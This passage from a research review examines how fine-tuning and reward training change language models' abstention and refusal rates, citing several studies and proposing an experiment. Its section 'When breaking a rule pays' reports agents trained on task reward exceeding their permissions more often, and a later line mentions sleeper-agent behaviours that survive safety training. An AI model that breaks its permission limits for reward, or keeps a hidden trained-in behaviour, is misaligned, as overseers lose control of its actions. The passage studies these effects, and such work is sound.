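| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1-Instruct, 8B | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems, about 30%. Accuracy on answerable mathematics usually fell by 5 percentage points or less, but by up to 10 on one test. The results for factual questions are harder to interpret because Shi and colleagues didn't test answerable ones. A model that responds "I don't know" to 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also respond that way to many it could have answered.

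*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the effects of the training stages. It tests Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage, on unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. On most kinds of question, the models declined to answer more often after supervised fine-tuning and after the next stage, which trains on people's preferences between responses. After reward training on mathematics and checkable instructions, they declined less often.

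Supervised fine-tuning can also cause such losses. In Tülu 3, the supervised stage sharply reduced the model's tendency to decline questions that lacked necessary context. Kirichenko and colleagues also found an average drop of 24% in two reasoning models compared with the ordinary models they came from. Those two had learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, so the drop didn't come from a reward stage of their own.

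### When breaking a rule pays

An agent can sometimes earn more reward by exceeding its permissions. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes tasks in which the model knew the limits on its actions and could finish the work without breaking them. Before reward training, the model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts under restricted permission. Training on task reward alone lowered this rate to 25.0%. Training the original model on task reward minus a penalty for violations raised the rate from 72.9% to 91.7%, and the model also got more useful work done than before training.

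The same reward method can therefore erode or improve a safety behaviour, depending on what earns reward. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model for safety, and both its safety and its score on competition mathematics improved. Supervised training on the same safety dataset also made the model much safer but left its mathematics score about the same.

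Later training doesn't always remove what a model has learned, even when that is the aim. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers deliberately trained a behaviour into language models, and it persisted through later safety training.

### Isolating the supervised stage

None of these safety experiments shows how much of the behaviour taught by demonstrations survives reward training. Instruction-tuned models have usually also been trained on human preferences, so a refusal may not come from the demonstrations. Tülu 3 had a preference stage between its supervised and reward stages. Jin and colleagues used no preference stage, but their demonstrations taught mathematics, not safety.

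A cleaner experiment would fine-tune two copies of one base model, with safety demonstrations in only one of the two datasets. Both copies would then go through the same reward training on mathematics, with no preference training in between. If $b_1$ is the refusal rate of the copy that saw the safety demonstrations and $b_0$ that of the other, the surviving share of the demonstrations' effect is

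$$\frac{b_1^{\text{after}} - b_0^{\text{after}}}{b_1^{\text{before}} - b_0^{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose the two copies refuse 90% and 30% of harmful requests before reward training, and 70% and 40% afterwards. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 30, so half of the effect survives. Testing only the first copy would show a fall from 90% to 70%, which would make the loss look much smaller. Measuring the probability the model assigns to the demonstrated refusals would also help, since a model can keep refusing in words and for reasons that no demonstrator gave.
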